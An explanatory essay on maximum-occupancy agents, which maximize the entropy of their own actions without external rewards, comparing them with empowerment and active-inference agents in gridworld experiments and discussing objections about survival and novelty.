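In the four rooms, each step used one unit of energy and the agent died at zero. A random walker soon starved. The maximum-occupancy agent wandered when it had plenty of energy but went almost straight to the food when it was running out. It gave up entropy for a few steps to have more later. The robot behaved similarly after the experimenters added hunger and a source of food. They trained it with soft actor-critic and set all external rewards to zero.

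One of the four rooms moved the agent to a random neighboring square whatever it did. Agents that gave a positive weight, β, to the environment's entropy could spend much of their time in that room. Far-sighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food in a room where they didn't control their movement.

In another test, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. At β = 0 the agent left the fence open about half the time, but at β = 1 it left the fence open almost always, giving up some entropy in its own actions so that the pet could roam. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the objective counts only the unpredictability of the pet's position, so the agent would have done the same for a randomly rolling ball.

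### Comparisons with other drives

Two older theories also explain behavior without external rewards. An agent that maximizes *empowerment* seeks states from which its actions have the greatest measurable influence on what it will observe. An agent using *active inference* chooses actions that it expects will lead to preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the empowerment agent in the four rooms alternated between the middle of a room and the food, seeking places with many options but making little use of them.

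The forum post *Against Against Boredom* sketches a moral theory in which an agent acts to maximize the number of future states it can reach, which also gives it a reason to stay alive. That agent could meet its goal by standing at a crossroads forever. The maximum-occupancy agent has to take the different roads, because only the choices it actually randomizes add entropy.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) treats all three theories as ways of maximizing entropy under constraints. He objects that the survival instinct of maximum-occupancy agents depends on an unrealistic picture of death. When a real organism dies, its body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. Death should therefore attract such an agent, unless the model already separates the agent from its environment and gives it a set of actions to lose.

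The strength of this objection depends on β. Kiefer notes that the experiments use β = 0 by default, so only the entropy of actions counts, and a dead agent has no actions to choose among. When β is positive, the objection's strength depends on whether the designer's list of states includes the decaying body. The agent's will to live therefore comes partly from entropy and partly from the designer's decision about what to count.

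Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the three drives in a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners. The agent had to visit a source to find out whether it contained food. The maximum-occupancy agent traveled between the sources when it had more than half its maximum energy, and went for food more directly when it had less. The active-inference agent usually settled near one source. The empowerment agent also stayed local, but it planned only five steps ahead and the sources were eight moves apart.

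The most informative comparison was between agents whose choices were similarly random. Active inference has a setting that controls how consistently the agent picks its best action. At one value, the active-inference and maximum-occupancy agents had similar policy entropy and lifespans.

| Agent | Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | 13.3 |
| Active inference, similar policy entropy | 3.8 |

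The same amount of randomness can produce many long trips or a lot of shuffling about in one corner, depending on whether the agent plans for the entropy of its future choices.

This is a small test, and Moreno-Bote also helped originate the maximum occupancy principle. The grid may favor his theory, because an active-inference agent could be uncertain only about the two food sources. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such an agent to explore more widely in a world with more to find out.

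### Variety for the agent or for the observer

A maximum-occupancy agent is designed with entropy as its final goal, and in that limited sense it has variety of action as an end in itself. It doesn't randomize in order to learn. In the grid and cart experiments, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed the best policy from a complete description of the environment, so there was nothing for the agent to learn. It also doesn't randomize to guard against a wrong reward, since it has no reward.

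The goal is very different from a wish for novelty. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that such agents find certain states "interesting" regardless of experience, unlike agents that seek novelty or try to reduce their prediction errors. The mouse's ten-thousandth lap around the obstacle has the same value as its first. When they say the behavior looks playful "to the human eye", they are describing an observer's impression. People who watch the mouse for a minute see it tease the cat and escape by different routes, but after a week they would probably see the same game repeated endlessly.

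Suppose an agent must choose between a bare cell with nine buttons that do nothing and a large world full of things to discover, which offers eight actions at every step. Both places are deterministic, and the agent can stay in either forever. At α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the cell is worth 219.7 nats and the world 207.9. The agent therefore chooses the cell with odds of about 116,000 to 1, whereas anyone with the value Yudkowsky describes would choose the world.

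A designer could bring an entropy term closer to a human value for variety by treating interest like hunger. The state would include a reserve that falls when the agent repeats itself and rises when it learns something, and the agent would lose its ability to act when the reserve ran out. Such an agent would look for new things to learn the way the simulated mouse looks for food. But it would do so to stay able to act, so novelty would again be a means to something else.
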